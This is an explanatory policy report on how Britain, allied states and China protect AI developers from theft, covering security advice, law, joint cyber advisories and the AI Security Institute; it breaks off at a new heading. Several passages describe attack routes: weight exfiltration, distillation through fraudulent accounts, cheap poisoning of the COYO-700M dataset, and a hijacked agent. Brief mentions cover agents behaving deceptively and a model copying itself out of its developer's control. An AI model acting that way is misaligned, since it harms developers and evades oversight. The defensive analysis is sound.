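# How the United Kingdom, allied states and China protect their own AI developers

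## What states are trying to protect, and the instruments they have

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains advanced AI models rather than only using them. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and several governments now treat those on their territory as national assets to protect from theft, the poaching of staff and foreign takeover. Their common worry is state threats, meaning hostile activity by or for a foreign government, such as espionage, theft of technology or covert investment. British agencies mostly respond by offering advice and signing agreements. Japan checks the backgrounds of people who will see protected information, South Korea and Taiwan have laws against sending listed technologies abroad without permission, and China licenses exports, restricts the travel of some AI staff and has stopped the sale of a company.

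### What a developer has that others want

The most obvious asset is the file containing a model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training until the model gives good answers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, describes the weights as an AI company's crown jewels because they cost so much to make and so little to use. It cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023. To run a stolen copy, a thief would need only computing power, at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and knowledge of the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. The weights themselves may reveal that architecture. The thief would also be free of the developer's monitoring and restrictions.

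A stolen training method doesn't give the thief a model ready to run, as stolen weights do, but the thief can apply it to every model trained afterwards. For this reason, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build, rates some methods above any single model. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Its example of a valuable method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learnt the technique before its publication could have improved each later generation of its own models. The rival would still have needed chips, data and engineers, so a method is worth most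 to a thief who already has a serious AI industry, and perhaps most of all to one with good engineers and too few chips.

Raw data matter relatively little. RAND pointed out that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy them from commercial suppliers. A rival can do the same. The developer's way of choosing and cleaning the data is harder to get, and belongs with the methods. Some companies also design their own AI chips and the clusters that join thousands of chips into one machine, which lowers their costs and their dependence on the chipmaker Nvidia. The staff are another asset because they know how all of this works and which attempts failed. The last asset is the company itself, since a buyer acquires everything else along with it.

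### How developers lose it

RAND's 2024 study listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The 2026 study lists 44 ways to steal methods, including six new ones that arise mainly because people can pass on an idea by talking. Six broad routes are enough to compare what governments do: intrusion, dishonest insiders, hiring, purchase, publication, and copying a model by querying it.

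Intrusion often starts at a supplier. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, described two attacks on Fireworks AI, a Californian company that provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. In the second, criminals broke into an outside cloud provider, used it to reach Fireworks' development machines, and took datasets and other AI-related data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no documented case of a comparable theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, because national security experts told RAND that most attacks by well-resourced states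 never become public.

The best-documented insider case concerns chip and cluster designs. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. At the same time, he was founding an AI company in China and telling potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing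 AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Even with the files, the company and the investor pitches in evidence, prosecutors could not meet the criminal standard of proof for linking the theft to a state, and governments that want to act against state threats in particular will often face the same difficulty.

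Hiring is mostly lawful, which makes it harder to police, and an engineer who changes jobs can take valuable knowledge along without taking any documents. The twenty experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a small group, were most concerned about human sources: bribed staff, planted job candidates, former employees, and people who say too much at conferences. They thought even an amateur could exploit a former employee. Buying a company is also lawful, and transfers the most at once. When Google bought the London start-up DeepMind in 2014, the staff, methods and future models all passed to an American owner. Publication covers research papers, talks and open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, so guarding the remaining copies is pointless once a developer has released a model this way.

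The sixth route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, without needing the stronger model's file. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That September, the US agencies responsible for signals intelligence (NSA), civilian cyber defence (CISA) and federal policing (FBI) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in an advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation, which is a much weaker claim than that it directed it. Some of the advisory's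 details are also hard to reconcile with release dates: the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled by mid-2025 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September of that year.

Blocking one route by which a developer's technology can leak leaves the others open. Leading models run to terabytes, and an intruder with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy a two-terabyte weights file in about four and a half hours. If the developer capped the traffic leaving its servers at one megabit per second, the same copy would take six months, and someone would probably notice. But the cap would not stop the engineer who designed the training run from taking a job abroad, because the design fits, in RAND's phrase, "in the mind of an engineer". Nor would it stop a customer with a few thousand accounts from putting questions to the model.

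### Who has developers to protect

American companies make the strongest models, and other states have different things to protect. The United Kingdom hosts Google DeepMind's London headquarters and offices of US companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. British agencies are therefore protecting people and premises in Britain for owners in California, who make the final decisions. France has its own developer, Mistral, based in Paris. Naver and LG train models in South Korea, as do Sakana AI and Preferred Networks in Japan, while Taiwan's strength is in manufacturing advanced chips.

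China has the largest group of AI developers outside the United States, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), cites an estimate that Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about seven months. Four of the five best open-weight models are Chinese. According to BOFIT, export restrictions have left Chinese developers short of advanced chips, and they give models away to win users, hoping to earn money later from cloud and support services.

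A government gains little from restricting access to model weights that its companies already publish. It can still try to keep the methods behind them, the data, the engineers and the ownership of the firms. Controls on exports, travel and company sales are much better suited to protecting those assets than to protecting weights.

### Two meanings of "AI security"

Officials and researchers use the phrase "AI security" to mean both protecting developers from theft and protecting the public from what models can do, such as helping someone break into a hospital's network or make a weapon. The first is usually called protective security in Britain, and consists of measures that make an organisation harder to steal from, covering its people, premises, computers and dealings with others. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers both meanings, listing tamper-resistant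 hardware for storing weights alongside research into safer AI-written code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its testing serves mainly to protect the public rather than to protect developers from theft.

The two jobs overlap. People who obtain a stolen model have no reason to keep its safeguards, so the theft can endanger everyone else. EU law makes this link explicit. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to protect them against unauthorised access, release and theft. The accompanying code of practice extends the duty to a model that copies itself out of its developer's control, which is both a safety and a security problem. The two jobs can also conflict, because outside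 testers need access to a model before its release, and each extra person with access increases the risk of a leak.

### From advice to prohibition

Gekker and colleagues argue that AI developers need the state's help, even though they are rich and have every reason to protect themselves, because they face threats from other states that no single company can meet alone. As they disclose, several of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to developers and stands to gain from some of their recommendations. The most capable attacker on RAND's scale, which a co-founder of Irregular helped to draw up, is an operation of roughly a thousand specialists, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's legal cover. Companies also lack the classified intelligence they would need to know who is targeting them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies may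 be unable to put the strictest defences in place, such as background checks to government standard, without official help.

That help ranges from a leaflet to an order enforced at the border. Its forms can be ranked by how much choice they leave the company.

| Rung | What the state does | What the company must do | What follows a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Publishes guidance or warnings | Nothing | No penalty; the company bears any loss | British guidance for young technology firms |
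| Agreement | Signs a statement of shared intentions | Keep its word, normally without legal force | Lost goodwill or access | UK memoranda of understanding with AI companies |
| Vetting | Checks people and firms before it shares protected information | Submit to the checks and guard what it receives | Loss of access; penalties for leaks | Japan's security clearances |
| Licence | Bars a transfer unless an official approves it | Apply, and wait | Penalties for an unapproved transfer | China's controls on technology exports |
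| Prohibition | Forbids an act outright, or orders its reversal | Stop, or undo what it has done | Enforcement by border officers, regulators or courts | Exit bans, which stop a person from leaving a country |

Several terms in the table recur. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the domestic intelligence service MI5, provides Britain's advice on protective security. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on computer networks. A joint advisory is non-binding guidance that agencies of several countries publish together. Many come from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intended cooperation that normally creates no legal obligation. A security clearance is official permission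 to see protected government information after a background check. The licence rung includes core technology laws, which list technologies that a government considers too important to leave the country without permission. In China, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) licenses technology exports.

Some laws don't fit on the ladder. Criminal law punishes a thief like Ding after he has taken the files. The EU requires developers to keep risky models secure at all times, without an official deciding each case.

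An instrument on a higher rung is more compulsory but does not necessarily protect more. Export licensing binds companies that declare their exports but does not stop intruders. An exit ban keeps an engineer in the country but does not stop the engineer from talking to someone abroad. Advice can address every route by which technology might leak. For instance, the American advisory on distillation recommends, but does not require, that developers watch for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive, and share what they find with one another.

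## Security advice for young technology companies: the UK's Secure Innovation programme

The UK helps small AI developers mainly by giving them free security advice. Through the Secure Innovation programme, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explain to founders of young technology companies and their investors how to stop foreign states, competitors and criminals from taking what the companies have made. The programme covers all emerging technologies, and companies face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

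The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure published the first guidance on 12 May 2021. In 2023 the government replaced the latter with the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), whose remit extends well beyond infrastructure to businesses and universities generally. That October the heads of the Five Eyes' domestic security agencies met in California and announced five principles for technology companies: know the threats, secure your environment, secure your products, secure your partnerships and secure your growth. The NCSC and NPSA reissued their guidance under those headings.

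By 28 October 2024, all five countries had their own versions, according to the NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups*. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said that consistent advice would make things easier for companies working across the world, and named China as a state trying to steal start-ups' intellectual property. The American version, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Secure Innovation*, warns that Chinese law lets intelligence agencies compel companies to help them. The US government has since archived that page and no longer updates it. The British programme is still running and opened a new round of subsidised security reviews in October 2026.

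### The guidance step by step

The core of the programme is *Secure Innovation*, NPSA and NCSC's short booklet for founders. Suppose a 20-person company in Manchester follows it. The company trains a model that predicts how new battery materials will behave, rents computing power from a cloud provider, and works from a shared office.

The company first makes one board member responsible for security, so that someone raises the subject when the board makes business decisions. Nobody at the company works on security full time, so the chief technology officer takes the role.

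Next the founders list the assets the company could not survive losing, which may include people and knowledge as well as files. They list the model's weights, a cleaned set of laboratory measurements, and a training method that three engineers know by heart. For each asset they ask who might want it, how likely a loss is and how much damage it would do. The agencies concede that a small company can't protect everything against every threat, so the founders have to rank the risks. A stolen laptop is likely but would do little harm, because the company encrypts its disks. An engineer leaving with the weights is less likely but could put the company out of business. The founders record both risks in the register the company already uses for its financial risks.

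The agencies then advise putting a physical or digital barrier around each critical asset and giving access only to people who need it. Four of the 20 staff keep access to the weights, and the system records every download. The company stores its backups separately from the main system. It also adopts the agencies' minimum IT protections: a firewall and antivirus software, strong passwords with a second login step for important accounts, prompt updates, and a way to wipe lost phones. Because it doesn't control the office network, it sends its traffic through an encrypted connection.

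The agencies recommend designing security into the product from the beginning and having a plan for intellectual property. For example, founders must choose between patenting a training method, which would publish it, and keeping it secret.

Partnerships require more judgement, and the agencies suggest that founders ask why they are collaborating, with whom, what they will share and how they will protect it. The NPSA's *Secure Innovation for investors* describes a failed deal between Smiths (Harlow), a British engineering firm, and China's Future Aerospace. Smiths agreed the £8 million deal in 2017 and shared sensitive details after receiving the first £3 million. Future Aerospace then withdrew. Smiths had reportedly lost its licence to make military equipment because of its Chinese links, and by February 2020 it was facing administration.

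When a foreign fund offers the battery company £5 million and asks to see the training code first, the founders find out whose money it is and show test results instead of code. A confidentiality agreement helps, but according to the American guidance it is unlikely to stop someone who is hostile from the start. The founders also need to check their suppliers, so they ask the cloud provider how it protects customers' files and write security terms into the contract.

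Some of the guidance for founders at this stage covers legal requirements. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, investors must obtain government clearance before making certain acquisitions in 17 areas of the economy, including AI. Export controls can apply to software and to technical knowledge shared in conversation, so a company may need a licence before it explains a controlled technology to a customer abroad.

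A growing company that follows the advice manages the risks of travel and hiring. Its engineers take laptops with nothing valuable on them to conferences overseas. It confirms the identity and work history of every recruit, and looks further into the finances and criminal records of those who will handle model weights. It checks contractors in the same way. All staff receive security training, and managers look for unusual downloads or changes in behaviour, to which the agencies want them to respond with support rather than blame. The company also assumes that someone will eventually breach its security, so it writes down in advance whom to call, who makes decisions and who keeps the record.

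### Tools and subsidised reviews

Founders who want something shorter than the booklet can begin with a quick start guide. The NCSC also points them to a free online tool that produces a personalised action plan from their answers to a few questions about the business.

The investor guidance presents the same advice as questions to ask before investing, such as whether the board discusses security and whether the company screens its recruits. The NPSA also suggests that investors consider writing security requirements into the funding agreement. This can make the state's voluntary advice a contractual duty without legislation.

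The most substantial help is a visit from a security professional. According to Innovate UK's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*, the government pays £2,500 of the £3,000 cost and the company pays the rest. Applicants must be British businesses with fewer than 250 people in a sensitive or priority sector. The company picks a reviewer from an approved list. The reviewer visits, writes a confidential report that NPSA and NCSC officials may see, and follows up after six months. The company also receives a £300 voucher towards Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certificate for basic computer security.

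The grant doesn't cover the cost of carrying out the recommendations, and the reviewer doesn't try to break into the company's systems. Innovate UK doesn't issue a certificate or logo for the review, because nobody audits whether the company has acted on the recommendations.

### The criminal law behind the advice

A start-up that ignores all of this still has the protection of the criminal law. Section 2 of the *National Security Act 2023*, in force since 20 December 2023, created an offence of obtaining or disclosing trade secrets. Prosecutors must prove four things:

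1. The accused obtained, copied, recorded or kept a trade secret, or disclosed it or gave someone access to it.
2. The accused had no authority to do so.
3. The accused knew this, or ought reasonably to have known it given what else they knew.
4. The conduct met the "foreign power condition", which links it to a foreign state.

The maximum penalty is 14 years in prison, a fine, or both. A trade secret is information that specialists in the field don't generally know, that would lose commercial value if they did, and that its owner could reasonably be expected to protect. The owner need not have actually protected it, so the battery company's weights could qualify even if all 20 employees were able to download them. The offence covers secrets in any industry, whereas the South Korean and Taiwanese core-technology laws apply to listed technologies.

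The fourth element is the hard one. Jonathan Hall (2025), in *State Threats Legislation in 2024*, his first report as the law's independent reviewer, distinguishes two ways of meeting it. In the first, the accused acted for a foreign power, perhaps with its money or agreement, and knew or ought to have known it. In the second, the accused intended to benefit a foreign power, even if that power was unaware of it, and prosecutors don't have to say which power it was. Hall thinks Parliament added this second route partly because covert instructions from a state are difficult to prove.

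It might not have made much difference in a case like that of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose espionage convictions were overturned for lack of evidence on this point. A British prosecutor who couldn't show that Ding was working for the Chinese state would still have to prove that he meant to benefit it.

The offence is also broad because prosecutors don't need to show any harm to the United Kingdom's safety or interests. Hall warns that only the foreign power condition keeps an unscrupulous business rival, or a journalist with a leak, from facing a national security trial. The Attorney General must approve each prosecution. But Hall notes that the law generally allows reverse engineering, which means working out a secret from a product on sale. It is therefore unclear whether the offence covers distillation, because the copier learns from answers that the developer sells, but often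 gets them through fraudulent accounts and against the developer's terms.

No prosecution for the trade-secrets offence appears to have been made public. Hall found no detailed official statistics on how the authorities use the Act, and recommended that the government set a date for publishing some. The known cases concern other offences. The Crown Prosecution Service has reported the convictions of two men who carried out surveillance in Britain for China, and of men acting for Russia's Wagner Group who set fire to a warehouse holding aid for Ukraine. In October 2026 police charged a member of the Royal Navy with obtaining protected information to benefit a foreign power (Reuters, *UK police charge member of Royal Navy under National Security Act*, 2026).

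The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 has since allowed the government to designate bodies linked to a foreign state. According to *The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 explained*, by the law firm Gherson, prosecutors then don't have to prove that link afresh in every case. Receiving a material benefit from a designated body is itself an offence, which could matter for an engineer who has taken such a body's money but hasn't yet handed over any files.

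### Uptake and limits

Over 500 companies had made action plans by October 2024, but it is not known how many then followed them. The UK government's *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*, the July 2025 announcement of the reviews, cites NPSA findings that 39% of companies had only one protective security or cyber measure in place and 55% did not screen new staff. It doesn't specify which companies the NPSA asked, or when. If the figures are roughly right, many companies still lacked some of the cheapest precautions in the booklet after four years of free advice.

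The results of the reviews are also hard to judge. After a pilot in 2023, 98% of participants said that they knew enough to identify threats to their business, and the same share promised further action. In the same announcement, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that 98% of businesses *lacked* that knowledge, which looks like the pilot's result reversed. techUK's *Launch of the Secure Innovation Security Review Scheme* (2025) adds that 89% thought their £500 was well spent. All of these figures describe how people felt after a visit they had volunteered for. The six-month follow-ups would be much better evidence, but no results from them seem to be public.

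It is also unclear whether enough companies have applied to fill the places on offer. The first round offered up to 500 reviews on a first-come, first-served basis, and Business Wales was still looking for applicants near the deadline. The current round has just over 300 grants and closes on 31 January 2027. The government hopes to reach up to 1,000 companies in total by 2029.

The agencies favour advice partly because they want British research to stay open. It depends on foreign partners, staff and money, and the guidance is meant to let companies keep all three. Security also has to be cheap, because a start-up that devotes its first year to it may not survive. The agencies argue that founders have their own reasons to act. In the NCSC's 2021 launch announcement, *British tech startups offered help to keep innovations secure*, technical director Ian Levy called good security "a sound investment"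 that makes a company more attractive to investors. *New secure innovation service earns strong endorsement*, published by Business West, a business group promoting the scheme, offers some support for this. It reports that some companies signed up to show customers that they took security seriously. Founders are probably also franker in a voluntary scheme, since they have less reason to hide weaknesses from a reviewer who can't fine them.

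The appeal to self-interest is persuasive when the company would bear most of the loss from a theft. It is weaker when a theft would strengthen a foreign army or put a dangerous model into circulation, because a founder has no commercial reason to pay to prevent harm to others. A government that relied on advice alone would accept whatever level of protection suited the company.

Innovate UK argues that states weigh risks and benefits when they choose targets, so a company becomes less attractive if it makes theft harder and more likely to be noticed. This is plausible for the battery start-up if a thief could get something similar from a dozen other firms, but much less plausible for a developer with one of the world's best models. A firewall, a second login step and a few reference checks would hardly deter the most capable attackers on RAND's scale.

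The advice is more useful against approaches that look like ordinary business, such as a generous investment offer, an invitation to speak abroad or a job application with an excellent CV. These are similar to the routes through people that most worried RAND's experts, and a careful founder can reduce the risk at very little cost. But the booklet contains nothing specific on model weights or distillation, and a developer the size of Google DeepMind is too big for a subsidised review. A small company can also outgrow the advice without noticing if its model turns out to have a military use. It would then need the allied cyber agencies' technical guidance on AI systems, or British research on protecting weights, in which AISI is involved.

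## Joint advisories by allied cyber agencies

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries, sometimes with others, publish joint advisories on securing AI systems. These go into much more technical detail than Britain's Secure Innovation programme, and explain, for example, how to check that nobody has tampered with training data.

One agency usually leads a joint advisory and others join. For example, Australia's signals intelligence agency led the 2026 guidance on AI agents. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security joined it and four other agencies, according to the Canadian notice, *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*. Most of the signatories are signals intelligence agencies or parts of them, so they learn of attacks that companies never see. New Zealand's agency also has access to the most advanced models and works with the companies that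 provide them, according to NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*.

Joint advisories draw on the signing agencies' expertise but have no legal force. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which announced the May 2025 guidance on AI data, only "encouraged" defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The 2026 guidance on AI agents ends with a disclaimer that it is not legal advice and that the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

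### The first guidelines

In November 2023, Britain's NCSC and America's CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with agencies from 16 other countries, including France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The guidelines advise developers on each stage of an AI system's life, from design to operation, and warn that an attacker could reproduce a model by taking its weights or by querying it, as in distillation.

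*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, led by the NSA, followed in April 2024. The agencies wrote it for organisations that run models built by someone else, but it contains their most direct advice on protecting weights, which is to keep them in isolated storage, such as a separate high-security zone of the network, and restrict the connections through which other software can reach them. Developers can do the same with their own models. The technical guidance of 2025 and 2026 has no section on protecting weights, so developers still have to rely on the 2024 document for joint advice on the subject.

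### Keeping training data intact

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which five other agencies co-wrote, covers three dangers: data from outside suppliers may be wrong or harmful, attackers may alter data (poisoning), and the data a model receives in use may come to differ from its training data as the world changes (drift). The agencies recommend ten practices, including recording where data came from, sorting it by sensitivity, limiting access accordingly, encrypting it and wiping old drives.

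Poisoning can sabotage a developer's model by making it unreliable or training harmful behaviour into it, but it does not give the attacker a model to run.

COYO-700M, a public dataset of captioned pictures used to train image models, lists web addresses from which developers download the pictures. Some of those addresses have expired, so an attacker can buy them and put up different pictures for developers to download. Citing research from 2023, the agencies put the cost of an effective attack at as little as $60 for COYO-700M and roughly $1,000 in many other cases.

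Under the recommended defence, the compilers calculate a hash for each picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and publish the hashes with the list. The developer recalculates the hash after each download and discards any picture that doesn't match. It screens the rest for anomalies, adds a digital signature to the collection, and stores it in a database that keeps a permanent record of every change. An engineer who crops a picture saves the cropped version as a new entry and signs it. Before a training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer abandons the run and audits the whole database. These later steps also guard against insiders, who could alter the pictures after the download.

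A matching hash proves only that a picture hasn't changed since the compilers listed it, so a picture that was harmful from the start will pass. Material collected from the open web is harder to check, because there is no trusted original to compare it with and legitimate pages change all the time. The agencies suggest, for example, accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the developer would lose pairs that appear on only a few.

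The agencies say that organisations that can't examine web-crawled data properly should not use it for now. A company training a small specialised model could accept this restriction, but the developer of a large language model hardly could, because such a model learns from a great deal of the web. The agencies admit that they can't yet prescribe exact filtering methods and call the task "a best-effort endeavor".

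The agencies give more definite advice about suppliers. A company that builds on someone else's model inherits any effects of poisoned training data, so they recommend asking the supplier to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. A developer that sells models needs records good enough to sign such a certificate. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, suppliers can sign it more easily, but it gives buyers less assurance.

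As a rule of thumb, the agencies also say that a gradual decline in a model's performance suggests drift, while a sudden change suggests an attack. An attacker who made small changes over several months would probably go unnoticed.

### AI agents and advanced models

An AI agent uses a model to plan and carry out tasks through other software, often without a person approving each step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published jointly that May, sorts the risks into five groups:

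- agents with more access than they need
- insecure design and set-up
- agents that behave in unintended or deceptive ways
- failures that spread between connected agents and tools
- actions that nobody can trace to a cause

In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an AI purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. At an AI developer, an agent might have access to training code or model weights. Background checks on staff would not detect a hijacked agent, which the agencies describe as a kind of insider threat that can copy data out using its legitimate access.

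To control access, the agencies want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity and only the permissions its task requires. Its credentials should expire when the task is done, and the system should reject any agent not listed in a central register. Important actions, such as deleting critical records, should need a person's approval, and the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions count as important.

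The agencies advise developers to record every exchange between agents and every use of a tool, and to prevent the agents from writing to the logs. If an agent asks to delete a log, the system should hold the request until a person has reviewed it. The agencies concede that such logs can become huge and repetitive, which makes it hard to find the few lines that matter.

Outside tools need checking because attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. The agencies recommend getting tools only from trusted sources and asking suppliers for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. Agents should then be able to use only approved versions of approved tools.

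The agencies' broadest recommendation is to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. An ordinary company can follow this by waiting to use agents for other work. The advice is awkward for an AI developer, which has to test its agents on demanding work before it can sell them for that purpose.

In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies followed this with a three-page statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They warned that advanced models would transform both attack and defence within months, and that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation. They asked leaders of organisations to connect fewer systems to the outside, install security updates faster, deal with outdated systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They said these measures were not new but had become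 more urgent. The advice also applies to AI developers, but the statement treats advanced models as a danger to everyone else and contains nothing on protecting the companies that make them.

### How advice became a European standard

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which it intended from the start to turn into an international standard. The code justifies separate rules for AI by pointing to weaknesses that ordinary software lacks, such as data poisoning. After a public consultation, the government added a principle on the end of a system's life, which covers transferring a model or its training data to a new owner as well as shutting a system down.

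Officials took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which adopted the European standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. The standard also builds on the cyber agencies' 2023 guidelines, published just over two years earlier, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026).

ETSI's standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles. Like the advisories, several of them cover protecting assets, securing infrastructure and the supply chain, documenting data and models, and monitoring how the system behaves. A standard is easier to enforce than an advisory because an outsider can check whether a company meets it. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and a companion document explains how to assess conformity. National standards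 bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard does not cover academics who build systems purely for research.

The standard, EN 304 223, is still voluntary. Its "shall" provisions bind a company only if it claims to comply, or if a contract or law requires it to. But a bank buying an AI system can require compliance by citing the standard in the contract, which is much easier than turning an advisory into contract terms.

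Advisories can themselves put pressure on companies. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned companies that compliance expectations around agents would grow and advised them to keep records of how they reduce the risks. Law firms have a financial interest in such warnings, but the advice is sensible. After a breach, a customer's lawyers could well ask why the company had ignored published guidance from six government agencies.

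The main argument for common wording is that it spares companies conflicting demands. The AI Standards Hub presents the European standard as a baseline that organisations can adopt consistently, and techUK expects the British code to change to match it. A developer with customers in London, Paris and Sydney could then document its training data once instead of three times. The benefit is small while the advice is optional, since a company can ignore any version it dislikes, but it could be large once customers and regulators start asking for proof of compliance. Common wording hasn't yet reduced the amount companies have to read, as the guidance on agents refers readers to about thirty further resources.

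### Changing signatories and audiences

The group of countries behind the advice varies from one document to the next, as do the readers it is meant for.

| Date | Document | Countries whose agencies signed | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | 18, including all the Five Eyes | Developers of AI systems |
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | All the Five Eyes | Organisations running models built by others |
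| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | Five Eyes without Canada | Mainly organisations using AI |
| May 2026 | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | All the Five Eyes | Developers, vendors and users of agents |
| June 2026 | *The AI shift in cyber risk* | All the Five Eyes | Leaders of any organisation |

Canada's absence in 2025 probably made little practical difference, since a Canadian company could read the same text. It matters more that agencies in France, Japan and South Korea, which all have AI developers to protect, signed the first guidelines in 2023 but none of the four later documents. Developers in those countries can't assume that their own governments agree with the newer advice, which makes common wording less useful.

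Recent guidance on problems specific to the leading developers has come only from the United States. The September 2026 advisory on distillation tells developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and describes a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", that hide who is asking the questions. NSA, CISA and FBI called for a response that includes allied nations, but no allied agency signed the advisory. The following month, American agencies published voluntary guidance on containing models during tests, again without allies, as Johnson reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Allied governments may have been reluctant to accuse Chinese companies by name, which would explain their absence from the advisory but not from the testing guidance.

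Much of the joint advice covers access controls and logs, which don't address hiring or takeovers. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the American government should treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. The joint advisories leave security decisions to the companies. The agencies don't appear to have published figures on how many developers follow their advice.

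## The UK AI Security Institute and its turn to national security

Britain also has a government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff work directly on the leading developers' models, often before their release. AISI is a research directorate of the science department and has no legal power over any company. Most of its work protects the public from what models can do, but since January 2026 it has also been part of a government programme to prevent model theft.

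### From safety to security

The institute opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it at the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. It took over the work of a taskforce that had started earlier that year with £100 million of public money. Its first remit ranged from bias and misinformation to the possible loss of human control over AI. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Staff studied more than 30 leading systems in roughly its first two years.

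On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on how people might use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory would help assess the risks from the most advanced models. The institute would also draw on the NCSC's expertise and work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government, universities and companies that ministers had announced in November 2024. The partnership was set up to study how AI affects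 national security.

None of this concerned theft from AI developers. In his announcement, Kyle described AI as something that criminals and hostile states might use, but didn't mention that they might steal it.

The institute has grown quickly. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and by December 2025 its testing team was the largest of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). The October 2026 budget gave it another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News. It also has a close connection to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) shows that Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser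 on AI until the end of September 2026.

### Testing what models can do

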